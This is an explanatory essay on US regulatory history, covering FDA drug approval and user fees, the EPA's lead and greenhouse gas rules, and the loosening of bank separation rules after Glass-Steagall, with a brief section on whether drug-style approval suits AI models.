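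The FDA formalised accelerated approval in 1992. A company normally has to show that a drug helps patients live longer or feel or function better. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, which is a measurement "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, such as tumour size or the number of immune cells in the blood. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trials don't confirm it.

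Congress addressed slow reviews in the same year with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies pay the FDA fees, and the agency uses them to hire reviewers and commits to deadlines. The FDA takes about two months to accept an application for review. For most entirely new drugs, its current goal is to decide within ten months of acceptance, or six months for priority drugs. Paying the fees does not guarantee approval, and by law the fees must add to the money Congress provides rather than replace it. By the mid-2020s, fees from all the industries the FDA regulates covered nearly half of its budget and about two-thirds of its spending on human drugs.

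The fee law expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate new goals, consult patient groups and others, and send Congress a proposal. Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* explains that the current law expires on 30 September 2027 and the next proposal is due by 15 January 2027. Congress has renewed the law six times, although a sunset clause normally makes a law more vulnerable. Both the FDA and the industry have strong reasons to want it renewed, because if it lapsed, the FDA would lose much of its money for reviewing drugs and companies would wait longer for decisions.

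The renewals have also given Congress regular chances to change the approval rules. In 1997 it let the FDA accept one good trial plus "confirmatory evidence" instead of the two trials the agency had usually wanted. In 2007, after the painkiller Vioxx turned out to cause heart attacks, it gave the agency more power over drugs already on sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a separate law, passed with large majorities in both parties. It required the FDA to consider how "real-world evidence", such as medical records and insurance claims, could support new uses of approved drugs, and it encouraged more flexible trial designs.

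### Whether flexibility saved the regime or weakened it

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) gives the industry's case for the fees. In 1992 the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug, and 70 percent of new medicines were approved abroad first. The median is now 12 months for standard reviews and 8 for priority ones, and about 70 percent of new medicines reach the United States first. The Chamber is a business lobby and compares an average with a median, but that can't explain an improvement this large. The new medians also match the FDA's deadlines once the two months for acceptance are included, which suggests that the deadlines affect how reviewers work. Faster reviews removed the drug lag, which had been the critics' best argument, while the requirement to prove effectiveness stayed in place.

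However, the FDA now depends on companies whose products it judges, and those companies help set its goals every five years, which creates an obvious risk of capture. Accelerated approval has also left some ineffective drugs on sale for a long time. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, won accelerated approval in 2011. Its confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA did not withdraw approval until 2023. In 2021 the agency approved Aduhelm for Alzheimer's disease because it reduced a protein in the brain, although outside advisers had not been convinced by the evidence that it helped patients. Aduhelm's maker abandoned the drug in 2024.

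Both arguments have merit. Flexibility probably protected the law from repeal but made some decisions less reliable. Congress has sometimes corrected this problem. In December 2022, for example, it let the FDA require companies to start a confirmatory trial before receiving accelerated approval, and it made failed drugs easier to withdraw.

Some economists still think the regime is too strict. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that after a 2017 law made it easier to bring generic drugs to market, more generic manufacturers entered and prices fell. The gain to consumers outweighed the estimated loss from weaker incentives to innovate. The paper also finds enormous net benefits from the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. But a pandemic is unusual, because many people die with each week of delay and trials can produce results quickly.

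### The FDA in 2025 and 2026

The recent threats to the regime have come from inside the government, and none has required a new law. The Trump administration laid off thousands of FDA employees in 2025, and many others retired early or left. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency still had more than 1,000 vacancies that November. Marty Makary, the commissioner, resigned in May 2026, and the White House later withdrew its nominee to replace him. At the end of November, it named Sara Brenner acting commissioner. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term.

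The drug industry has not welcomed a weaker regulator. The Chamber of Commerce, which usually favours less regulation, asked for money to restore the number of reviewers to "appropriate levels". But Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, describes the proposed fee agreement as the first in thirty years to be shorter, be cheaper and involve less hiring.

Makary had also created a national priority voucher, which promised a decision in one or two months for drugs that served government priorities. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called that timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", as RAPS's *DIA* reported. The agency awarded 22 vouchers, but McGovern (2026) found in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that it had awarded none since Makary left. The health department says the pilot is continuing. The programme had no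 statute of its own, so it lost momentum as soon as its sponsor left.

A change in the evidence the FDA expects may last longer. In February 2026 Makary and Vinay Prasad, who ran the FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced that one trial with confirmatory evidence would become the default for new drugs. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) acknowledge that requiring two trials screens out more useless drugs, which have a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial by luck but only about a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. They argue that researchers now understand much better how drugs work, so other evidence can replace a second trial that might cost $30 million to $150 million. They would still ask for more trials in some cases, such as when it is unclear how a drug works.

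A second trial adds more protection when fewer of the drugs that reach this stage work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, only 100 of them work, and a trial detects a working drug nine times out of ten. After one trial, 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones pass, so about 20 percent of the drugs that pass are useless. After two trials, 81 working drugs pass and probably at most one useless drug does. If 500 of the 1,000 drugs work, less than 3 percent of those that pass a single trial are useless. The new policy is therefore fairly safe where earlier evidence is strong, but risky where it is weak.

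The FDA acknowledged this problem in its draft guidance of June 2026, which warns against relying on the usual statistical threshold when a drug seemed unlikely to work before the trial, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). The law firm also thinks the policy could shift the burden onto the FDA to justify asking for a second trial. The policy reinterprets a statute that Congress has not changed, so a later commissioner could reverse it in the same way. Former senior FDA officials criticised how Makary and Prasad had developed and announced it, according to Al-Faruque's *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026). The agency's cancer specialists had already been approving most drugs on single trials, so the policy will have more effect in other fields.

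### Drug approval as a model for AI

Some writers on AI policy want similar approval for the most capable AI models, and several proposals in Congress would let the government block a model's release. *Certified Safe* (2024) urges policymakers to seriously consider such a system, but says they would first need to put several other measures in place. It draws on work by Carpenter and Carson Ezell, who saw important differences between drugs and AI. Regulators would find an AI product harder to define, its possible harms are much less certain, and different companies may build, adapt and deploy the same model.

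A drug company tests a fixed compound for a stated use, whereas AI developers revise their models often and people use them for almost anything. A medicine also does little harm before doctors give it to patients. An AI model could cause harm while its developer is still testing it or using it internally, so a review just before release might come too late. When Congress demanded proof of effectiveness in 1962, medical researchers already had the controlled trial, which they had been refining since the 1940s. AI researchers have no equally established way to estimate how likely a model is to cause a rare catastrophe.

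## Leaded petrol and greenhouse gases: evidence as a defence and as a target

Pollution regulators rarely have evidence as clean as that from a drug trial. Nobody could expose half the children in a city to lead and compare them with the rest, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to infer harm from surveys, laboratory work and models. The companies it regulates can usually find something in that evidence to dispute. In the 1980s the evidence against leaded petrol was good enough to help persuade an administration to drop its plan to relax the limits. In 2026 the agency withdrew its finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, mostly without disputing the science.

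### Acting before proof of harm

Refiners had added lead to petrol since the 1920s because it was a cheap way to raise octane, which keeps engines from knocking. The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the EPA restrict a fuel additive if its emissions endangered public health or damaged pollution-control equipment. Lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers were about to fit to most new cars, so in 1973 the EPA required many filling stations to sell unleaded petrol. That December it also ordered refiners, on health grounds, to cut the average lead content of all their petrol in steps, to 0.5 grams a gallon by 1979.

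The health case was harder to make because the EPA couldn't trace any particular child's illness to petrol, although it knew that high doses of lead poisoned children and that cars put lead into air and dust. The Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, and other companies sued, arguing that the law, which covered emissions that "will endanger" health, required proof of actual harm. A panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with them in 1975.

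The full court reversed that decision by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that danger means a risk of harm, so a regulator does not have to wait for harm to occur. The EPA could consider both how likely an injury was and how severe it would be, and a small chance of a severe injury might be enough to justify regulation. In 1977 Congress wrote this approach into the Clean Air Act, which now covers pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare", wording that later applied to greenhouse gases too.

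### A plan to relax the limits

Four weeks after taking office in 1981, President Ronald Reagan signed Executive Order 12291. It required agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of every major rule, generally one that would affect the economy by at least $100 million a year. As far as the law allowed, agencies were to act only if the benefits to society outweighed the costs, and to choose the option with the largest net benefit. The White House budget office reviewed the analysis before an agency could issue the rule. James Miller, an economist who had helped discredit airline price control, was the first to run these reviews. Both supporters and opponents expected the order to restrain regulation.

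A task force under Vice President George H. W. Bush put the lead limits on a list of rules to reconsider, and in February 1982 the EPA proposed to relax them. Small refiners and the makers of lead additives had asked for relief. Newspapers then reported that the EPA's administrator, Anne Gorsuch, had led a small refiner in New Mexico to believe that she would not enforce limits the agency was about to change.

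By this time the evidence was much better than in 1973. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and colleagues had published a study of schoolchildren near Boston, none of them with obvious lead poisoning. They measured lead in the children's baby teeth, which store it for years, and compared 58 children with high levels with 100 with low levels, allowing for differences such as the parents' intelligence and social class. The high-lead group scored about four and a half points lower on an IQ test. Teachers who did not know the lead levels also described children with more lead as more easily distracted and less persistent.

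Critics, some with industry funding, attacked the study for years. An EPA panel decided in 1983 that the analysis neither proved nor disproved the effect, and the agency accepted the result only after Needleman reanalysed the data. Federal investigators later cleared him of misconduct.

A national health survey was harder to attack. Between 1976 and 1980, government scientists measured blood lead in a large sample of Americans. The average fell by about 37 percent while the lead used in petrol fell by roughly half. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) explains why the EPA thought the fall in petrol lead had caused the fall in blood lead. Blood lead rose every summer, when people drove more, and fell afterwards. The relationship held after allowing for income, nutrition and other sources of lead. In separate experiments, researchers altered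 the isotopes of the lead in petrol so that they could identify it in people's blood. All these methods suggested that petrol had supplied about half the lead in Americans' blood during the 1970s.

In October 1982 the EPA tightened its limit on lead in petrol, after first planning to relax it. The old limit applied to the average lead content of all the petrol a refinery made, so refiners could put more lead in each leaded gallon as unleaded sales grew. If three-quarters of a refinery's output was unleaded, the rest could contain 2 grams a gallon and still meet an average of 0.5. The new limit was 1.10 grams in each leaded gallon, and the agency phased out the looser limits for small refiners. A group of small refiners sued, and the D.C. Circuit examined the agency's change of position and the link between petrol and blood lead before upholding the 1.10 limit (Environmental Law Reporter,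 1983). The judges added that the evidence would have justified a complete ban.

Science was one of several reasons the EPA changed its mind. Doctors, state health officials and members of Congress had protested, the New Mexico story had embarrassed Gorsuch, and many large refiners did not want the limits relaxed. The survey gave all these opponents specific evidence to cite, and the agency found it difficult to explain away.

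### The 1985 analysis

Lead use then fell more slowly than the EPA had predicted. One reason was that drivers were putting leaded petrol, which was cheaper at the pump, into cars built for unleaded. A 1983 EPA survey found this in 15.5 percent of such cars. William Ruckelshaus, who had replaced Gorsuch, proposed a much lower limit in 1984. The final rule, issued in March 1985, cut the limit from 1.10 grams to 0.50 that July and to 0.10 in January 1986.

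Reagan's order required a full analysis because the new limit would raise refining costs by more than $100 million a year. Schwartz and colleagues used a computer model of American refineries to find the lowest cost of making the same amount of petrol with and without the limit, and took the difference as the limit's cost. They estimated the following for 1986, assuming the rule would stop 80 percent of the misuse of leaded petrol.

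| Effect in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Children's health and schooling | 600 |
| Adult blood pressure | 5,897 |
| Less of other pollutants | 222 |
| Lower car maintenance | 914 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Total benefits | 7,821 |
| Refining costs | 608 |
| Net benefits | 7,213 |
| Net benefits without blood pressure | 1,316 |

Three-quarters of the estimated benefits relied on new studies linking lead to high blood pressure in men. The studies were so recent that the EPA did not rely on them in choosing the limit. It didn't need them because the savings on spark plugs, exhaust systems and oil changes exceeded the cost of the rule.

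The estimate for children was cautious. The authors predicted that the rule would keep 172,000 children below 25 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, the level at which federal health officials recommended follow-up. They valued each case at $3,500 ($900 for medical care and $2,600 for extra teaching), which gives the $600 million in the table. They left out lasting damage to children's intelligence and any benefit to children whose levels were already below 25. Critics could therefore reject Needleman's findings about low doses without changing the result.

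The paper also compared the new limit with stronger enforcement. Annual inspections of cars not already subject to them would cost about $650 million, more than the limit would, and would do nothing about legal users of leaded petrol, who bought about 85 percent of it.

A procedure meant to restrain regulation thus supported one of the strictest rules of the Reagan years. The test under the order was whether benefits exceeded costs, and for lead they plainly did, so the administration that had set the test could not easily object to the result. In a later review of 15 of its analyses, the EPA concluded that such work leads to stricter rules as often as to looser ones, and counted lead as the largest gain, at $6.7 billion. But the agency had an interest in praising its own analyses, and lead was an unusually favourable case because doctors could measure it in blood and levels responded within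 months. Harms that nobody can measure or price tend to count as zero in this kind of analysis.

### Refiners with something to gain

The limits cost some refineries more than others. Large refineries usually had the equipment to raise octane by further processing. Small, simple ones depended on lead, and some had built a business on selling high-lead petrol under the looser limits for small refiners. A uniform limit removed that advantage, so large refiners that had already invested in unleaded petrol stood to gain. Noll and Owen saw established firms' interests change in the same way under other pollution laws.

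From 1982, a refinery that used less lead than the limit allowed could sell its unused rights to another. In 1985 the EPA also let refineries save unused rights for the next two years, which Schwartz and colleagues expected to cut the cost of the rule by about $200 million. Refineries that could replace lead cheaply now earned money by doing so early, and small refineries could buy rights to give themselves more time to comply.

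The additive makers tried to reverse the phase-down in 1978, 1982 and 1985, according to the Environmental Defense Fund (2011), an advocacy group that had campaigned for the phase-down. But their market shrank each year as more of the old cars that could use leaded petrol were scrapped.

### How one finding came to support the climate rules

In 1999, 19 organisations asked the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars under the Clean Air Act. The agency refused in 2003, saying the act gave it no such power. Massachusetts, 11 other states and several groups sued, and in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) the Supreme Court ruled by five to four that greenhouse gases are "air pollutants" under the act. The EPA could decline to regulate them only for reasons based on the act, such as a judgment that they did not endanger anyone.

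The act's section on vehicles requires the EPA to set standards once it finds that emissions from new vehicles contribute to pollution that may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare. In December 2009 the agency made that finding for six greenhouse gases, relying mainly on assessments by American scientific bodies and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It cited deaths in heat waves, worse smog, rising seas and threats to water supplies, among other harms. American vehicles produced about 4 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and 23 percent of the country's. The EPA set limits for cars in 2010 and for heavier trucks in 2011.

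The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) explains that only the vehicle rules depended directly on the 2009 finding. The rules for power plants, oil and gas facilities and aircraft had separate legal triggers, although the EPA cited the finding as scientific support for them.

The finding survived its first fifteen years. Opponents in Congress introduced resolutions and bills to cancel it, but none became law. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit upheld it, and the Supreme Court declined to review that part of the decision. The first Trump administration weakened the vehicle standards but left the finding alone. Anyone who wanted to reverse it on the science would have had to answer in court a very large body of evidence that grew stronger every year.

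### The Supreme Court narrows agencies' powers

The law changed more than the science did. The law firm Davis Polk points out that the D.C. Circuit used *Chevron* deference when it upheld the finding. Under that doctrine, which came from a 1984 case, judges accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if the reading was reasonable. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

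The Court had already developed the "major questions" doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress before an agency settles an issue of great economic and political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) it used the doctrine to reject a plan that would have moved electricity generation away from coal. Two other decisions in 2024 weakened agencies more generally. One let a company challenge many kinds of federal rules up to six years after a rule first harms it, however old the rule is. This matters less for the EPA's air rules than for many others, because the Clean Air Act has its own short deadlines for lawsuits. The other decision required the Securities and Exchange Commission to go before a jury when it seeks fines for fraud.

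### The rescission and the arguments about it

President Donald Trump ordered a review of the finding on his first day back in office in January 2025. The EPA proposed to withdraw it that August and did so on 12 February 2026, along with every greenhouse gas standard for road vehicles. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) gives three main grounds, each meant to be sufficient on its own.

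The EPA now reads "air pollution" in the vehicle section as pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, as smog does. In its view, *Massachusetts* settled only that greenhouse gases are air pollutants and never required the agency to regulate them. It also argues that it was wrong in 2009 to make a finding without setting standards at the same time, and to judge the danger from global emissions separately from the contribution of American vehicles.

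Opponents reply that the act defines effects on "welfare" to include effects on climate, and that the 2007 ruling makes little sense if a gas can be an air pollutant but the warming it causes can never be air pollution. *Loper Bright* doesn't settle this dispute, because under it judges also owe no deference to the EPA's new reading. The 2007 majority called the text unambiguous and did not need *Chevron* to reach its result.

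The major questions argument is probably the agency's strongest before the current Supreme Court. The vehicle rules had grown strict enough to push carmakers towards electric cars, and Congress never voted for that. It had funded climate research since the 1970s without telling any agency to cut emissions, and it had repeatedly failed to agree on a climate law. Supporters of the finding answer that Congress deliberately wrote the act broadly to cover dangers it could not foresee. The section has also always authorised emission standards for new cars, so the EPA was not using an obscure power for a new purpose.

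The EPA's remaining argument is that regulating vehicle emissions would be futile. It calculated that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would reduce warming by about 0.037°C by 2100, roughly a quarter of the recent variation in measured global temperature. The figure may well be right, but the comparison is less persuasive, because short-term variation doesn't show how much harm a lasting increase does. And if 25 sources each produced 4 percent of the world's emissions, this reasoning would excuse all of them. The agency's better point is that American drivers would bear large costs for a benefit that depends mostly on what other countries do.

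The EPA had originally also proposed to argue that the science of 2009 was wrong or too pessimistic. Its draft drew on a report by five researchers the Department of Energy had chosen, all sceptical of mainstream climate science. In September 2025 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence had since become stronger. The final rule left out the scientific argument. According to the rule, the administrator "continues to harbor concerns" about the science, but the agency has no reason to resolve them because it lacks legal authority. The law firm Jackson Walker's *EPA Rescinds Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding, Repeals All Vehicle GHG Standards* describes the omission as a deliberate legal strategy. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Trump EPA’s Endangerment Finding Repeal* calls the repeal a "bad-faith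 rulemaking".

The legal strategy could also make the repeal harder to reverse. If the agency had only reached a different scientific judgment, a later administration could have changed it back. But if the Supreme Court decides that the act does not cover climate change, only Congress can restore the rules.

Cost-benefit analysis had little influence this time. In 2024 the EPA estimated that its newest vehicle standards would bring net benefits of about $2.3 trillion by 2055. In 2026 it estimated that repeal would bring between a net loss of $180 billion and a net gain of $920 billion. The Congressional Research Service explains that the 2026 analysis put no value on climate damage or on illness from dirtier air, and that two of its four scenarios ignored fuel costs after two and a half years. The EPA replied that such estimates were too uncertain to use. It advertised savings of $1.3 trillion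 in its *Final Rule*, but also stated there that it had not relied on the analysis for any part of the decision.

### Where the litigation stands

The rescission took effect on 20 April 2026, and the challenges are before the D.C. Circuit. Menton (2026), in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*, reports that the first suit was filed on 18 February and that in April the court set deadlines only for preliminary motions. Menton supports the rescission and suspects that the challengers want to delay the case until a new president can reverse the policy in 2029. In July about twenty states, together with cities and environmental groups, asked for a 30-day pause. They said that the EPA had replaced the analysis behind its futility argument after public comment had closed. In the motion, which Menton quotes, they object to "previously undisclosed methodologies, data, assumptions, and inputs".

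By mid-August the court had not ruled on the procedural motions or set a timetable for the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) on Watts Up With That?, a blog that also favours the rescission. Chemnick's *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (2026) reports that environmental and health groups filed another suit in June over the EPA's procedures.

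If the case reaches the Supreme Court, the challengers will face a less sympathetic group of justices than in 2007. *From Massachusetts to Major Questions*, a Georgetown law article written after the rescission, notes that none of the five justices in the *Massachusetts* majority remained on the Court, while three of the four dissenters did.

On 14 September the EPA repealed most of the 2024 limits on carbon emissions from power plants and proposed to repeal the rest. EPA (2026) justifies the completed repeal on the grounds that equipment to capture carbon dioxide is not available at the scale and pace the limits required, and estimates savings of up to $310 billion. Earthjustice's *Trump’s EPA Rolled Back the ‘Endangerment Finding.’ We’re Taking Them to Court* (2026) cites the earlier projection of up to $370 billion in net climate and health benefits from the same limits. The proposal to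 repeal the remaining limits might stop later administrations from regulating these emissions at all, according to CBS News' *EPA to eliminate limits on climate pollution from power plants* (2026).

### Why evidence protected one rule better than the other

Evidence had some effect in 2026, because the EPA gave up its attack on the science. But climate research can't show what Congress meant by "air pollution". The lead rule was much less exposed to a challenge over the law's meaning. The act expressly allowed the EPA to control fuel additives, and once *Ethyl* had settled how much proof the agency needed, opponents had to argue about harm and cost, where they were weakest.

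The two problems also differ in ways unrelated to the quality of the research. Lead harmed American children close to where it was emitted, and a blood test could show parents the benefit of a lower limit within a year or two. The benefits of cutting carbon dioxide are spread across the world and over centuries, and no test can isolate the effect of one country's cars or, so far, the risk from one AI model. Industry also had less to lose from limits on lead. Replacing it cost refiners about $600 million a year, but they could still sell petrol, whereas strict climate rules threaten petrol sales.

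In 1990 Congress wrote the lead decision into law, banning leaded petrol for road vehicles from the start of 1996, by which time few drivers wanted it. No later administration could then bring leaded petrol back by reinterpreting an older law. Congress has passed no comparable limit on greenhouse gases from vehicles. A 2024 House bill to name them as air pollutants failed, as had earlier bills to exclude them.

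## Banking rules: built after crashes and loosened between them

In 1933 Congress passed a law separating ordinary banks from Wall Street, but the law did not protect that separation the way a clear statute protected the ban on leaded petrol. From 1987 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank and a leading bank regulator, weakened the separation by reinterpreting two words of the law. Congress repealed much of what was left in 1999. Strict new rules followed the crash of 2008, and Congress loosened some of them in 2018.

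### What the 1933 act separated

Commercial banks take deposits and make loans, while investment banks raise money for companies and governments by buying their new shares and bonds and reselling them to investors, which is called underwriting. In the 1920s many large banks did both, running the securities business through affiliates (companies under the same ownership). About 9,000 banks failed between 1930 and 1933. Early in 1933 Senate investigators showed that National City Bank's affiliate had sold the public Peruvian bonds that its own staff considered bad risks.

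The Banking Act of 1933, usually called the Glass-Steagall Act, gave firms a year to choose between commercial and investment banking. J.P. Morgan kept its deposit business, and some of its partners left to found Morgan Stanley. Senator Carter Glass, one of the act's sponsors, wanted bank credit to go to industry and farming rather than to speculation in shares. *Glass-Steagall Act Modernization?* (Jackson, 1996) says Congress also meant to keep banks sound and to prevent self-dealing.

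The same act created federal deposit insurance and limited the interest that banks could pay. Maues, in *Banking Act of 1933 (Glass-Steagall)*, notes that the separation of commercial and investment banking was uncontroversial at the time, but President Franklin Roosevelt threatened to veto the bill over deposit insurance. Small rural banks wanted the insurance, and large banks expected to end up paying for it. Deposit insurance is still in force despite that dispute, while most of the separation is gone.

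### How the Fed reread two words

Section 20 of the Glass-Steagall Act barred banks from affiliating with a company "engaged principally" in underwriting securities. This implied that an affiliate could do some underwriting, but the act didn't specify how much. In 1987 one applicant argued that a firm's principal business is its largest, so underwriting could supply up to half of an affiliate's revenue. The Fed was stricter. It ruled that underwriting could not be a "substantial" activity and put the ceiling at 5 to 10 percent of revenue. It started at 5 percent, over the objections of its chairman, Paul Volcker, and raised the limit to 10 percent in 1989. In December 1996 it decided to allow 25 percent.

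The limit covered only securities that banks could not underwrite themselves, such as corporate shares. Revenue from government bonds counted towards an affiliate's total revenue but not towards the limit. An affiliate that earned $90 million a year from government bonds could therefore earn another $4.7 million from restricted securities under the 5 percent limit, $10 million under the 10 percent limit and $30 million under the 25 percent limit. The increase from 10 to 25 percent tripled the revenue allowed from restricted securities, although Congress had not amended the law.

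The Federal Reserve's *Revenue Limit on Bank-Ineligible Activities of Subsidiaries of Bank Holding Companies* (1996) gives the reasons for raising the limit to 25 percent. The Fed had supervised these subsidiaries for nine years. It had also let them deal in corporate shares and bonds, which bring in more revenue for the same amount of activity than the securities it first allowed. That justifies some increase, though not obviously one to 25 percent. The notice also cites two studies which found that bonds underwritten by bank affiliates in the 1920s were at least as good as those underwritten by independent investment banks. These studies weakened the old charge of self-dealing, but they provided little evidence about the risks of the far larger firms that might now form.

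The securities firms' trade association sued over the 1987 and 1989 decisions and lost both times. In the first case, the court also struck down an extra limit that the Fed had placed on each affiliate's market share. Courts then followed *Chevron*, which told them to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so an agency would probably find this kind of loosening harder to defend today.

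Few people outside finance commented on the 25 percent limit. Of the 42 comments the Fed received, 26 came from banks and their trade groups and one came from a community group.

### Why securities firms stopped defending the wall

For decades, investment firms had policed the separation because it kept banks out of their business. In 1971, for example, a mutual fund trade group persuaded the Supreme Court to stop banks from running a type of investment fund. The separation was a safety rule, but much of its protection came from client politics, and that protection weakened as the separation became less valuable to the investment firms.

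By the mid-1990s banks and securities firms were doing some of each other's business. Brokers had offered accounts with cheque-writing since the 1970s, and large companies increasingly borrowed from investors instead of banks. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Cracking the Glass-Steagall Barriers* reports that banking firms had won a significant portion of bond underwriting, but little of the more lucrative underwriting of shares. The busiest affiliates were already close to the 10 percent limit.

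Securities firms were also at a disadvantage because a bank's owner could buy a securities firm within the Fed's limits, but a securities firm that bought a bank would have had to restrict its other business. So in 1996 their association asked Congress for comprehensive reform instead of defending the old law. It opposed the 25 percent limit partly because it expected banks to lose interest in a new statute once the Fed had given them most of what they wanted. Seven of its members wrote separately to disagree.

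FindLaw's *Removal of Three Section 20 Firewalls Enhances Opportunities for One-stop Shopping* explains that the higher limit made it possible for banks to combine with securities firms. The Fed also began to remove the 28 "firewalls" it had imposed to limit dealings between banks and their securities affiliates. In 1997 Bankers Trust bought the brokerage firm Alex. Brown.

In April 1998 Citicorp, the successor to National City Bank, agreed to merge with Travelers, which owned an investment bank and several insurance companies. The Fed's reading of section 20 allowed the investment bank, but a separate law barred bank owners from most insurance underwriting. A new bank owner had two years to sell any business the law did not allow, and the Fed could extend that to five. The companies merged anyway and lobbied Congress to change the law in time. Congress did so in November 1999 with the Gramm-Leach-Bliley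 Act, which the Senate passed 90 to 8.

Sam Peltzman's theory that regulation ends when the rents it creates run out fits this case better than it fits trucking. The securities firms had less and less to protect, and they could earn more by joining the banks than by suing them.

### Whether repeal contributed to the 2008 crisis

Citigroup, the company created by the 1998 merger, is the best evidence for critics of repeal. Its investment bank packaged home loans into complex securities, and the group kept tens of billions of dollars of those it believed were almost risk-free. When their value collapsed, the government put $45 billion into Citigroup and guaranteed about $300 billion of its assets. A strict version of the 1933 rules would have kept that business away from a bank with insured deposits. The economist Joseph Stiglitz also argued that combining the two industries spread investment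 banks' risk-taking culture to commercial banks.

Defenders of repeal answer that most of the firms at the centre of the crisis had not used the freedom it gave them. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were investment banks without a large commercial bank. Washington Mutual failed on home loans, which the 1933 act had never restricted, and ordinary banks could always buy many kinds of mortgage securities. Repeal may even have helped in the emergency by making it easier for JPMorgan Chase to take over Bear Stearns and Bank of America to buy Merrill Lynch.

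The Heritage Foundation's *The Glass–Steagall Act* also objects to the word "repeal". Four sections of the 1933 act separated commercial and investment banking, and the 1999 law removed only the two on affiliates and shared directors. Banks themselves still may not underwrite most corporate securities.

Defenders of the 1999 law are probably right that the crisis would have happened without it. Citigroup might have been smaller and less exposed, but by 1999 the Fed had already permitted most of the combining of commercial and investment banking that critics blame on Congress.

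### Dodd-Frank and the $50 billion threshold

Congress responded to the crash with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The act left the two industries together and regulated the combined firms more closely. Bank companies with at least $50 billion in assets had to meet tougher standards for capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) and liquidity (cash and assets they can sell quickly). They also had to undergo stress tests, which estimate their losses in an imagined recession, and write plans for how they could fail in an orderly way.

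Midsize banks complained that the threshold caught firms too small to endanger the economy. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), asked the Senate to raise it. Even Barney Frank, one of the act's two namesakes, came to think that $50 billion was too low. He had joined the board of Signature Bank after leaving Congress.

In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion. Kitco's *US Fed points finger at Trump-era rollback for SVB demise* (2023) reports that many Senate Democrats joined all the Republicans in supporting the change. The Fed could still apply tougher standards to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, but in 2019 it chose fairly light ones for most of them. The rollback was partial, since the strictest rules for the largest banks stayed in place.

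### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) held deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March. Signature Bank failed two days later.

With about $212 billion in assets, SVB was more than four times the old threshold and 15 percent below the new one. Seven weeks after the bank failed, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of the failure, and its staff worked out which rules the bank had escaped.

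| Rule | Without the changes of 2018–19 | What SVB faced |
|---|---|---|
| First Fed stress test | 2020 | 2024 |
| Stress tests run by the bank | Twice a year | None after 2018 |
| Liquid assets for a 30-day crisis | Full requirement | None before late 2023 |
| Paper losses on bonds available for sale | Reduce capital | Left out |

The liquidity and capital entries depend on SVB's foreign business, which had passed a separate $10 billion threshold. The Federal Reserve concedes that under the old rules the bank might have kept that business smaller to avoid the liquidity and capital requirements.

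In February 2023 SVB had about 83 percent of the liquid assets that the full rule would have required, leaving it about $14 billion short. It had already lost $40 billion in deposits when its managers predicted that it would lose more than $100 billion more on 10 March. The extra $14 billion would have covered about a tenth of both sums together. Counting the paper losses would have cut its main capital ratio from 12.1 to 10.4 percent, still well above the required 7 percent. The Fed's stress tests in those years mostly used scenarios with falling interest rates, so an earlier test could easily have missed the problem.

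These figures support the objection that the old rules would not have stopped the run once it began. The Fed replies that stricter requirements might have led SVB to raise capital or choose different assets years earlier. That seems likely enough to count against the 2018 law, though nobody can show that the bank would have survived.

The review also blamed SVB's managers and the Fed's own supervisors. The Fed counted 31 unresolved supervisory findings at SVB, about three times as many as at similar banks. Supervisors spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they delivered it. The review attributed part of this caution to a policy change under the previous leadership, which had made staff reluctant to apply large-bank standards early.

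Patrick McHenry, the Republican who chaired the House banking committee, called the review a "thinly veiled attempt" to justify stricter regulation. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* argues that inflation and the Fed's own interest rate increases deserved the blame that the review gave to the 2018 law.

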